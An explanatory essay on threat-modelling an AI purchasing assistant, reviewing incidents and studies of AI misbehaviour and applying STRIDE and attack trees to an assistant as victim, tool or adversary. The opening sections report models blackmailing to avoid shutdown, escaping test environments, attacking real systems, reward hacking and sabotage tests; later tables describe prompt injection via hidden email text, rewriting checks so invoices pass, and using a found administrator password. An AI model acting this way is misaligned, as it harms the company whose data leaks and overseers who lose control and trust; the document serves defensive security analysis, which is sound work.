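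In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, newer models took severely harmful actions in fewer runs. Mythos 5 took at least one in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether such gains reflect better training or models becoming better at recognising tests. The newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

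These percentages can't be used to predict how often a purchasing assistant would misbehave. The simulated exercise used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody orders an attack. But some models also misbehaved in work other than hacking. In simulated software and data tasks that the models could not finish within their limits, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

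### From gaming a score to wider harm

Developers train agents on many practice tasks that a program scores. Some tasks have flaws that let a model score well without doing the work, and exploiting them is called reward hacking. When Anthropic examined the training of Mythos 5, it flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of practice episodes, depending on the stage, because the model had recognised a constraint and justified breaking it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the justification was essentially that the tests wouldn't check whether it had complied. In another episode, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

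An Anthropic paper from November 2025, quoted in mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), found that reward hacking can spread beyond the practice tasks, which makes it more than a quality problem for developers. Models that had learned to reward hack pervasively also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues. How far the behaviour spread depended on how the training presented the hack, and it spread less when the researchers told the model that the hack was acceptable. A model that learns to cheat against the rules seems to learn something broader than the particular cheat.

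A later experiment, described in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack. In a simplified simulation, this version attacked a copy of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

The researchers made these models misbehave on purpose, so the experiments show that reward gaming can grow into something worse, not that it has done so in a commercial model. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models' attempts to leave their test environments, but it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning of Mythos 5. It did identify one decision it now regards as a mistake. It left some practice tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure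 out of the final training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them much more usable.

A purchasing department would probably have preferred that version too, since an assistant that keeps trying is easier to like than one that gives up. The trend is still encouraging. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

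### Blackmail in an invented office

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, is the evidence usually cited for deliberate opposition. Researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and will shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Other scenarios tested whether models would leak confidential documents to a competitor.

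*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from the study in which the researchers conclude that the harmful behaviour arose "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning" and state that they knew of no such case in real use.

Critics called the scenarios contrived, and the researchers conceded much of this. They had ruled out gentler options and placed the affair right beside the shutdown notice, where a reader of fiction would expect it to matter. If a language model continues the story in the obvious way, its behaviour may be weak evidence of its own aims. The researchers replied that they wanted to know whether models would act this way at all, and they had one result that was evidence against mere play-acting. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5%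 of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

The incidents of 2026 further weaken the objection that models misbehave only in fictional scenarios. The objection is reassuring only if a model can recognise when a scenario is fictional, and Mythos 5 attacked the real internet after mistaking it for a simulation.

Later tests for deliberate opposition have found less. In an experiment described in Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, AISI gave four newer Claude models safety research to do and a credible chance to undermine it quietly. None did so unprompted. Such a result would be stronger if models couldn't tell that they were being tested, but Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026) reports a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that they sometimes can. The case for deliberate opposition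 in today's products therefore rests on staged scenarios and specially trained models.

### Takeover risk or a badly configured test?

Christiano draws a much darker conclusion from the general trend. He helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and had long expected AI to advance gradually and be made safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). Speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of a takeover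 in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Others see the incidents as ordinary engineering failures. When Anthropic disclosed the first ones, security specialists quoted in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) argued that the bigger lesson was about operational controls and identity management. They have a good case, because somebody misconfigured a network, the models had orders to attack, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

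The two camps are partly answering different questions. The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Mythos 5 carried on in the reruns where it acknowledged that the target might be real. Isolation is also a remedy for exercises, which can run without the internet, but a purchasing assistant needs to write to people outside the company to do its job.

The disagreement about takeover is over whether gaming and recklessness will develop into deliberate opposition as models become more capable, or whether developers will train them out first. The record so far doesn't settle this, since Mythos 5 behaved worse than the less capable models before it, but Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5. The manufacturer doesn't need the answer, because a 10% chance of takeover doesn't imply a 10% chance that its assistant will leak the supplier file. Someone who thinks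 takeover is absurd can still expect an overeager agent to send a file where it shouldn't.

### What an adversary model has to specify

"The assistant might be hostile" is too vague to plan for, because it covers everything from an assistant that defeats any defence to one that a reminder would stop. In an adversary model, a team specifies what it assumes the assistant knows, what it can reach, how many copies are running, how long it can persist, and what it is after. The team could base these assumptions on the four incidents, or assume worse to be cautious.

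| Assumption | In the four incidents | A harsher case for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A false belief about internet access, and no list of permitted systems | The company's rules and its routine checks |
| Access | A practice target and, by mistake, the internet | The supplier file, the scripting tool and the mailbox |
| Copies | One per run, with no coordination | One for each member of staff |
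| Patience | Roughly 10 to 34 hours on one exercise | Months, if the assistant keeps notes between tasks |
| Goal | Completing the assigned exercise | Something the company would reject |

If a company employs forty clerks, a dishonest one may work beside thirty-nine honest ones, because people differ in character. If it instead runs forty copies of one model, a bad habit in one is probably present in all of them, including any copy assigned to check the others' work, because they all come from the same training.

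The assistant's goal has the largest effect on which defences make sense. If its only goal is to finish its task, it will often take an honest way out, as the internal research model did, so a button marked "cannot complete" is a useful safeguard. The button would do nothing against an assistant whose goal was to leak the file.

Developers can list the assistant as an adversary without claiming that it is one. Shah and Flynn treat Google's internal agents as potentially misaligned, although their own data point mostly to misreading and overeagerness. They compare this to a driving instructor who trusts the student but keeps a second set of controls. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) takes the same approach. It rates severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across a model's behaviour as very unlikely, then separately assesses whether Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a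 catastrophe if that judgement were wrong. The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report, working from the report alone (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

Likelihood matters when the company decides what to spend. Suppose that losing the supplier file would cost the manufacturer $2 million, and that the chance of the assistant sending it out unprompted is one in a thousand each year. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. A check on outgoing attachments that costs $500 a year and catches half of such leaks would save $1,000 a year, so it is worth buying. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the same check would save $100 a year, and it is worth buying only if it also prevents enough other losses, such as those caused by the employee with a buyer.

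## Where does the assistant belong in a STRIDE model?

The manufacturer can weigh the cost of a threat only if somebody has written it down. STRIDE is a common way to list threats, and its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) presented it as a model for all of Microsoft's product teams. The paper appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, did not become public for over a decade.

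Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. They used "attack" only for what a malicious intruder does. Their examples of threats include faulty code that corrupts data and a user who deletes sensitive files by accident. By that definition, an assistant leaking a file unprompted is also a threat. Whether a team would find it depends on how the team uses the six STRIDE categories to list threats.

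### Six letters and four shapes

Microsoft's engineers later paired each letter with the security property that its threat violates. For example, *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) defines information disclosure as exposing information to someone not authorised to see it, which violates confidentiality.

The engineers also found that some letters apply only to some of the shapes in a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* explains that elevation of privilege makes no sense for a stored file, because a file does not run at any privilege level. This led to STRIDE-per-element, in which a team goes through the diagram shape by shape and considers only the letters that apply to each.

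| Threat | Property violated | External entity | Process | Data flow | Data store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Yes | Yes | | |
| Tampering | Integrity | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Yes | Yes | | Logs only |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service | Availability | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | | Yes | | |

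*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, omits the entry for logs from this scheme. Later versions include the entry because an attacker may flood or delete a log to hide what happened.

A simplified diagram of the purchasing system has two external entities (staff and suppliers), one process (the assistant) and one data store (the file of bank details). The four data flows are requests from staff, mail from suppliers, rows from the file, and outgoing mail. The table gives 4 threats for the external entities, 6 for the process, 3 for the store and 12 for the flows, or 25 in all. Many will turn out not to matter. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 for an even smaller diagram and expects the team to dismiss most of them. The method is attractive because people with little security training can use it to produce a competent list.

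Nearly all the entries describe something that can happen to an element, such as someone altering a file or crashing a process. External entities have the fewest because the team is not responsible for protecting them. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) defines them as "things outside your control". An attacker can impersonate a supplier, and a supplier can deny having sent an email, but the supplier is responsible for protecting itself from tampering.

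The method also assumes that a given design has a fixed set of threats, provided the diagram is accurate. It is harder to ensure the diagram is accurate when an assistant chooses its own steps. When the purchasing assistant found a matching service and sent it the supplier file, it created a business relationship that was not on any diagram.

### Drawn as a process

Most teams would start by drawing the assistant as a process inside the company's trust boundary, next to the file it reads. This works well for the victim role, because all six STRIDE categories apply and each leads the team to consider how an outsider could attack the assistant. Under elevation of privilege, Kohnfelder and Garg listed a form of the confused deputy in which a server carries out privileged operations for an unauthorised user, and the email with white text fits that description.

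The arrow between the assistant and the file is a problem because it never crosses a trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues discuss a similar arrow in a sales system. They write that a hardcore theorist might see no need to worry about processes inside the boundary, because "you trust them", while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They sympathise with both and recommend spending less effort on the arrow because it is less exposed. That advice is sound for a program that adds up sales figures, but it would lead the purchasing assistant's team to look least closely at the connection through which the whole file can leave.

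In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) applied STRIDE-per-element to a healthcare system built around a language model, and still assumed that flows within a boundary were secure "due to mutual trust". They gave interaction with the model its own trust zone, one of eight, so the model's answers cross a boundary before anything acts on them. But they sorted the threats into conventional cyberattacks, attacks on the model and manipulation through conversation. All three categories need an attacker, so a model that gave harmful advice because of its training would have no entry, despite the extra boundary.

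*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents that run on a user's own machine, has a similar limit. Its STRIDE table has a column for the attacker-controlled data that crosses each boundary. That column would be empty for the assistant that sent the file in order to close its queries.

Drawing the assistant as a process therefore in practice means assuming that it goes wrong only when someone attacks it or it has a bug. This assumption comes from the habit of looking for trouble where hostile data enters, and Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat does not require it.

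### Drawn as an external entity

The team could instead move the assistant outside the trust boundary and draw it as a rectangle, as it would a supplier. Hernan and colleagues made the same kind of change to the diagram of their sales system. Their first version showed the accounting program on each salesperson's computer. The revised version showed only external entities in its place, because an attacker who controls such a computer can send anything.

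*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, proposes much the same for language models. It recommends treating every model as a potential threat actor and denying it any asset that a threat actor should not have. In most of its scenarios, an attacker feeds the model hostile data, but one scenario requires no attacker. A factory relies on a model to halt production when conditions threaten lives, and a malfunctioning or malicious model leaves the machines running. Brauchler would keep the model and add a fixed check that stops the machines under conditions known to be dangerous.

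If the purchasing assistant is outside the trust boundary, every request it makes for bank details crosses that boundary, so the team has to decide what to check there. The team might allow access to one supplier's record at a time, or require a reason for more. The check can work without anyone knowing whether the request came from hidden white text, a dishonest employee or behaviour learned in training.

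However, the table gives an external entity only spoofing and repudiation. It would no longer prompt the team to consider a false account number in the assistant's notes, or an email that keeps the assistant busy all day, so it would leave out most of the threats to the assistant as a victim. It also covers little of the assistant's own conduct, because it has no entry for information that an external entity discloses. Shostack suggested in 2008 that other organisations might add one, "information disclosure by external entity", to cover some privacy problems. He didn't claim that the table was universal, since it focused on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates.

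The assistant is also only partly "outside your control". The manufacturer didn't train the model, but it writes the standing instructions, grants the permissions and can delete the notes. If the manufacturer followed Brauchler's rule strictly, the assistant could not read the bank details at all, which would defeat much of its purpose. Brauchler acknowledges that complete isolation limits what a system can do.

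A boundary check also misses harm caused by inaction. In the factory example, the model that fails to stop the machines sends nothing, so there is no request to inspect. The purchasing assistant could do similar damage by ignoring a supplier's warning about fraud because passing it on would reopen a closed query.

### Drawn as both

*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that AI leaves STRIDE intact but "breaks the idea that systems have fixed roles". An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor in the same system. Its example is an agent that books the cheapest flights for a company's employees.

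In the simplest version, the agent only looks up travel profiles and approved vendors in an internal database. Bishop Fox applies the six STRIDE categories and finds that replacing the agent with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats. Later versions give the agent access to airlines' systems and the company's approval process. If it can write to the approval database, someone could manipulate it into granting an approval, which Bishop Fox classes as tampering. For these versions, the article supplements STRIDE with MAESTRO, a framework that divides AI systems into layers.

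The actor labelled "adversarial AI" is mostly the other party's system. For example, an airline's system moves costs from the ticket price into fees so that the agent picks a more expensive flight that looks cheapest. The article also mentions an agent with too many permissions that uses its tools maliciously, but it does not explore why an agent would do this. In another case, the agent makes a mistake and books the right dates in a later year because those tickets cost less. The example shows how a team could apply the STRIDE categories, but it provides no evidence that doing so helps teams find more threats.

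The claim about fixed roles needs some qualification, because Hernan and colleagues already noted that a complete model would include a second diagram from the client's side, with the server as the outsider. A component's role has always depended on who drew the diagram. An assistant differs in that one team has to show it in both roles in the same diagram.

The manufacturer can do this by splitting the assistant into its harness and its model. The harness is ordinary software that the company can inspect, so it stays inside the trust boundary as a process. The model gets its own boundary. The team checks whatever reaches the model against all six STRIDE categories, and treats the model's requests to the harness as if an outsider had sent them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* similarly divides tampering into two categories, one for the point where software assembles the prompt and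 one for the point where it runs tools or loads skills, because different components guard each point. Microsoft also advises teams to treat prompt assembly as a security boundary.

The split shows where a check could detect each version of the leak. The white text is visible as it enters the model. The dishonest employee's request looks normal at that point because it comes from a legitimate user with a plausible reason, and with the matching service, nothing hostile enters at all. But in all three versions, the model sends the harness a request to attach the entire supplier file to an outgoing email, so the boundary between model and harness is the one place where a check could catch every version.

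This diagram takes more work because one extra process and two extra flows raise the number of threats from 25 to 37, before the team adds any entries for harm done by the model. The team also has to remember that an attack on the model can turn it into a threat, since a supplier who hijacks it can then make requests through it.

### Six letters in three roles

The six STRIDE categories are useful whether the assistant is a victim, a tool or a possible adversary, if they describe what the company has lost regardless of who caused the loss. The purchasing assistant provides an example for every combination of category and role.

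| Threat | Victim role | Tool role | Adversary role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Hidden text in an email passes for a request from staff | An employee has the assistant write to other companies in a supplier's name | The assistant signs an email as the finance director to get a faster reply |
| Tampering | A false supplier plants a new account number in the assistant's notes | An employee has the assistant alter a comparison so that an inflated invoice matches the order | The assistant rewrites its comparison script so that every invoice matches and the queries close |
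| Repudiation | The note omits who supplied the account number, and the sender denies it | An employee blames the assistant for an export that the employee requested | The assistant logs its message to the matching service as a routine enquiry |
| Information disclosure | The assistant sends the supplier file to a false auditor | The assistant sends the file to an employee's private address | The assistant sends the file to the matching service |
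| Denial of service | A hidden instruction keeps the assistant running scripts all day | An employee has the assistant flood a rival's mailbox | The assistant starts so many scripts to clear its backlog that the department's server stalls |
| Elevation of privilege | A supplier with no access to the file gets the assistant to read it | An employee with no access to the file reads it through the assistant | The assistant finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it |

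Information disclosure is the easiest STRIDE category to apply to the assistant. Shostack's definition concerns whether the recipient is authorised, and neither the false auditor nor the matching service is, so the sender's motive makes no difference. Elevation of privilege is harder to apply because nobody gains a capability. The dishonest employee may be fully entitled to see the file, and the assistant already has permission to read it and send mail. The team could call the leak a breach of authorisation only if it had written a narrower permission, such as one that lets a supplier's bank details go only to that supplier.

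Some harm fits none of the STRIDE categories well. Suppose the assistant learns to favour suppliers who reply quickly, because their queries close sooner, and the company pays more for parts as a result. Nobody has been impersonated, the records are accurate and the systems are running. Tampering is a poor fit too, because Hernan and colleagues define integrity in terms of who changes data and system resources and how, and the assistant has changed nothing it shouldn't have. STRIDE lists security failures, but an unwanted habit can also make an assistant bad at purchasing without causing a security failure.

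STRIDE's categories fit the assistant better than the standard remedies do. Hernan and colleagues recommend strong cryptography against many kinds of information disclosure. Encrypting the supplier file would protect it from a thief who stole the disk, but the assistant has to read the details to do its job. Encrypting the outgoing email would stop other people from reading it, but the employee's buyer still could.

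### From the loss to its cause

STRIDE has difficulty with the tool and adversary roles even when an authorised action with a harmful purpose crosses a trust boundary. If the team has drawn the assistant as a process next to the supplier file, reading the file crosses no boundary, but sending an email outside the company does. STRIDE even produces the right entries, since information disclosure applies to both the file and outgoing mail.

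Nothing in the method prompts the analyst to consider the assistant as the cause. Hernan and colleagues explain disclosure from a data flow as an unauthorised person reading data in transit. To find specific causes, they recommend ready-made threat trees, which are diagrams whose end points suggest attacks. Each tree in Shostack's *Threat Trees* (2014) ends with a node marked "other", which he concedes makes the tree complete only in a technical sense. He generally advises only security experts, aspiring experts and people with very valuable targets to spend much time on that node. The threat of an assistant leaking a file to clear its backlog would probably fall under "other".

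Kohnfelder and Garg saw part of this problem in 1999. After the six STRIDE categories, they listed several threats that software could not completely address without policies and procedures as well. One was the rogue administrator, against whom they thought there was "very little we can do". Another was trust abuse, in which software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy requirements, intentionally or not. Their example was a program that sends a user's profile back to its maker without asking. This closely resembles the case of the assistant and the matching service, except for who receives the data. The original paper therefore contains the closest precedent for the adversary role, but outside the six categories that most people took from it.

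### Extensions for AI

Several writers have since adapted STRIDE to AI, mainly by adding kinds of attack. These additions help to model the assistant as a victim and sometimes as a tool.

In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) kept the six letters and gave each a new meaning. (An older method from 2021 has the same name.) Tampering becomes poisoning of the training data or the model, information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data through repeated queries, and elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", in which someone gets round the model's safety training. They tested the approach on one chatbot in a sandbox, using the small model Llama-3-8b and 50 hostile prompts, each run three times. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the text of emails, the attacks' overall success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

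The result supports those two defences for that chatbot. It doesn't show that the new meanings help a team find threats, because there was no comparison with a team using ordinary STRIDE. The new meanings are also less flexible. A leaked supplier file is information disclosure in the original sense, but not in the new sense of recovering training data. An unprompted harmful act is even harder to place. Alignment bypass assumes that an attacker gets around an assistant's good behaviour, but the assistant that sent the file to the matching service had learned the wrong behaviour.

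In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) kept STRIDE's six categories and added a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. They also automated the analysis, using three models that can read images to examine a system diagram and a fourth to combine their findings into a threat model. They generated about 1,200 annotated diagrams for training and testing. Before this training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram; afterwards it also found poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. They report such examples along with training curves, which they say show signs of overfitting, meaning that the model may have learned its training diagrams too closely. Finding more threats doesn't necessarily make the analysis better, and the examples don't establish how many real threats the system misses.

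The A also differs from the other letters because it refers to how the harm came about, while they refer to what was lost. A file stolen through prompt injection therefore belongs under both A and information disclosure. A team could put the matching service under unsafe use of tools, but they would have to ignore the word "attacks" in the category's name.

STRIDE+LM has a place for harm without an attacker. Novack, an employee of the AI security vendor Aiceberg, adds "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding" to STRIDE in *Agentic AI Security* (2025), an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance. "Misunderstanding" covers poor assessments by a model caused by missing context or malicious interference. Novack assigns 7 of 25 threats from OWASP's lists to the two new categories, which suggests that the original STRIDE categories still cover most of them, but he reports no test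 of the scheme.

The misunderstanding category fits the case where an employee wanted Harlow's details checked and the assistant sent the whole file. It also includes a model that an attacker has misled, so it merges error with the victim role, although the two need different remedies. It fits the adversary role badly. The assistant that used the matching service had mentioned the ban in its working notes, so the problem may not have been a missing fact. Novack does, however, list misaligned behaviour among the threats that need new controls, such as live monitoring and human approval.

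*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) offers a separate checklist for the parts of a system that use language models. Its starting question, "What can go wrong with the LLM parts of the system?", is broad enough to include harm without an attacker.

Of the STRIDE extensions, ATFAA comes closest to giving the assistant the adversary role. It is a list of nine threats to AI agents, which Narajala and Narayan (2025) matched to STRIDE's categories in *Securing Agentic AI*. Almost every entry begins with attackers who manipulate, exploit or overload something, but one entry, under tampering, concerns an agent whose goals change, either all at once or gradually over many sessions. Seven security and AI specialists reviewed a preliminary version, and Narajala and Narayan describe the work as mainly theoretical, without extensive tests on live systems.

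Their example is a security agent that learns from manipulated feedback to put speed before verification, until it accepts suspicious access as an efficiency measure. The purchasing assistant learned in much the same way to put closing queries before following the company's rules, but its feedback came from an honest developer who chose the reward badly. Only the security agent is a victim of tampering, even though the two agents might behave identically.

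## How can an attack tree show a component that may change sides?

A team that draws an attack tree starts from a single loss, such as the supplier file leaving the company, and works backwards to the events that would cause it, whereas with STRIDE it goes through a diagram part by part. An attack tree suits the purchasing assistant because leaks caused by hidden text and by a habit from training end in the same loss, and so belong in the same tree. But the people who developed attack trees had in mind an attacker who picks a route and spends resources on it, and nobody did either when the assistant sent the file to a matching service to close its queries.

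### Opening a safe

The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised the method in *Attack Trees* (1999) with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is at the top of the diagram and is called the root. Below it are the ways to reach that goal: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. These are joined by OR, since any one is enough. Steps that are all needed are joined by AND. For example, to overhear the combination, an attacker has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it. The items at the bottom, which the team doesn't break down further, are the leaves.

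The team then gives each leaf a value and passes the values upwards by a fixed rule. If the values are costs, an OR node has the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node has the total cost of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would be to hire thugs to threaten the person, which would cost $60,000.

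The values are useful only if the analyst knows something about the attackers. Schneier points out that organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't use bribery. Each goal also needs its own tree, though trees can share branches. The fraud in which an employee has the assistant write to other companies in a supplier's name would need a separate tree, because it can succeed without the supplier file.

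### The guard with the keys

A plain attack tree shows only the attacker's moves. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) added the defender's. Any attack can have a countermeasure beneath it, which can in turn have an attack beneath it, and so on. In the paper's example, a data centre protects its customers' data with passwords. Attackers try dictionary words, so the company requires strong passwords. Staff then write these on notes, and attackers look for the notes.

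The same tree has a security guard who watches the building and therefore holds the keys to every room. This makes the guard worth attacking. A burglar could bribe or overpower the guard, or steal the keys, so the company installs video cameras.

The guard is a defence that can be turned against the building, much like an assistant with the company's credentials, but only a burglar ever turns him. No branch shows a guard who robs the building unprompted. A team could add one, since the notation allows an attack beneath any defence, but the team would then have to treat the guard's own act as a move by the attacker. The formal version of the method divides all basic actions into two separate sets, one for each player. *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* (2010) makes the same assumption explicit in its title, since one player in such a game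 wins exactly when the other loses.

The purchasing assistant doesn't fit either player, so the team can write the tree in terms of events instead of assigning the assistant to one. "The assistant attempts to send the file" describes the event whatever its cause, and the possible causes go underneath.

### The purchasing assistant's tree

The supplier file leaves the company if all three main conditions below hold. The numbers are invented, and those for the causes are probabilities per year.

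- **AND: the supplier file leaves the company**
  - **OR: the assistant attempts to send the file**
    - because of an outsider's injected instructions: 0.20
    - because a user asks for it and means harm: 0.05
    - on its own initiative: 0.01
  - The assistant can read the file: 1
  - Nothing stops the outgoing message: 0.5

A full tree would include errors such as the Harlow mix-up as a fourth cause. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the company's check on outgoing mail has one chance a year to stop the file, even if several causes are at work.

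If the causes are independent, the chance that none of them occurs in a year is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.752. The chance of an attempt is therefore 0.248. Multiplying this by 1 and by 0.5 gives 0.124 at the root, or roughly one leak every eight years. The team can now change one number at a time and see what happens:

| Change | Chance of losing the file in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.124 |
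| Injection falls from 0.20 to 0.10 | 0.077 |
| Injection falls to zero | 0.030 |
| Own initiative falls to zero | 0.120 |
| The outgoing check misses 0.1 of attempts instead of 0.5 | 0.025 |

Cutting the outgoing check's miss rate to a fifth would reduce the risk slightly more than eliminating prompt injection, which nobody knows how to do. Every attempt has to get past the check, so the whole risk would also fall to a fifth, whereas better resistance to injection reduces the risk from only one branch. Every attempt also depends on read access, but its probability is currently 1, so it does nothing to lower the risk. If the harness released only one supplier's record per task, no single attempt could send the whole file, though an assistant that kept notes might still collect the records one by one.

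*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents attack trees for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, used by a developer who runs a booking website and lets the agent answer customers' email. In one tree, a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to obtain other customers' records. The attack succeeds only if the instructions manipulate the agent and the data also gets out. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access blocked one route, but the agent could still email the records or leak them through an image address, as in EchoLeak, so the risk stayed at "very high". A list of permitted email recipients and a filter on links lowered it to "moderate". The rating for injection remained high throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers' mail.

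These are expert judgements on a three-level scale, so they don't measure how well the controls work. But they show that "nothing stops the outgoing message" is too simple as a single leaf. The purchasing assistant can also run scripts, and a check on email wouldn't stop a script from uploading the file.

### Adding the causes or taking the worst

The 0.124 is a total for the three causes combined, but most users of attack trees don't calculate a total. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) compares attack trees with fault trees, which are used in safety engineering. The two have the same basic structure, but engineers who calculate the probability of a failure usually want the total at an OR node, while security analysts usually take the highest value. They reason that an attacker may try only the most promising route, and that the probabilities of attacks are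 very hard to know anyway.

Under the highest-value rule, the purchasing assistant's root value is 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.10. The other two causes have no effect on it. The probability of own initiative could rise from 0.01 to 0.20 without changing the root value.

The rule of taking the highest value is wrong for this tree. It suits one attacker choosing between alternatives, such as a burglar choosing between a window and a door, but here a fraudulent supplier, a dishonest employee and a badly chosen training reward could all lead to an attempt in the same year. Van hamme and colleagues also take the highest value, but they acknowledge that their method may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. They recommend looking at all feasible paths as well as the easiest one.

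### When the checker is a copy of the sender

Multiplying probabilities at an AND node is correct only if the conditions are independent. In *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012) note that a team can use this method to pass probabilities up a tree only if the tree contains no dependent actions.

Dependence among the three causes makes little difference here. The probability at the root would be 0.13 if they never occurred in the same year and 0.10 if they overlapped as much as possible. Dependence between a cause and the check can matter much more.

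Suppose the manufacturer has a second copy of the assistant's model read all outgoing mail, and this check misses only 0.1 of the attempts caused by injection or misuse. The copy probably shares the assistant's habit of putting closing queries first, so it may approve a message that will close dozens of queries. Suppose it misses 0.9 of the attempts the assistant makes on its own initiative. This figure is also invented, and a real team would have to measure it.

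The risk from own initiative considered alone rises ninefold, from 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The total rises only from about 0.025 to about 0.031, because such attempts are so rare. (This applies the 0.9 only in years when neither of the other causes is at work. Applying it in every year with an own-initiative attempt gives about 0.033.)

How reassuring that is depends heavily on the 0.01, the hardest of the three probabilities to estimate. If the true figure is 0.10, the total is about 0.032 with an independent check that misses a tenth of all attempts, and about 0.092 with the copy as the checker. An independent check therefore also reduces the risk to the company if it has misjudged its assistant.

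The copy could share other weaknesses with the assistant. If it reads the supplier's email to decide whether a reply is appropriate, it will also read the white text. Suppose it then misses half of the injected attempts and 0.9 of those the assistant makes on its own initiative. The total rises to about 0.11, nearly back to the 0.124 the company had with its original check.

A team can show this in the tree by putting the check under each cause, with a separate miss rate each time, instead of once beside the attempt. But the diagram then no longer makes it obvious that one check serves all three branches. Kordy and colleagues describe a related problem in the data centre, where two nodes are labelled "Window" and nothing shows whether they are the same window. For more complicated cases, Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer combine attack-defence trees with Bayesian networks, which let the probability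 of one event depend on whether another has occurred.

### A leaf with no price

The team can at least assign a probability to the assistant acting on its own initiative, but not a meaningful cost. An attempt that nobody ordered costs no attacker anything, so the team might enter zero. Because the OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, the tree would then show an attempt as free, however expensive the company makes injection. If the team leaves the cause out instead, the tree shows only what outsiders and dishonest staff would have to pay.

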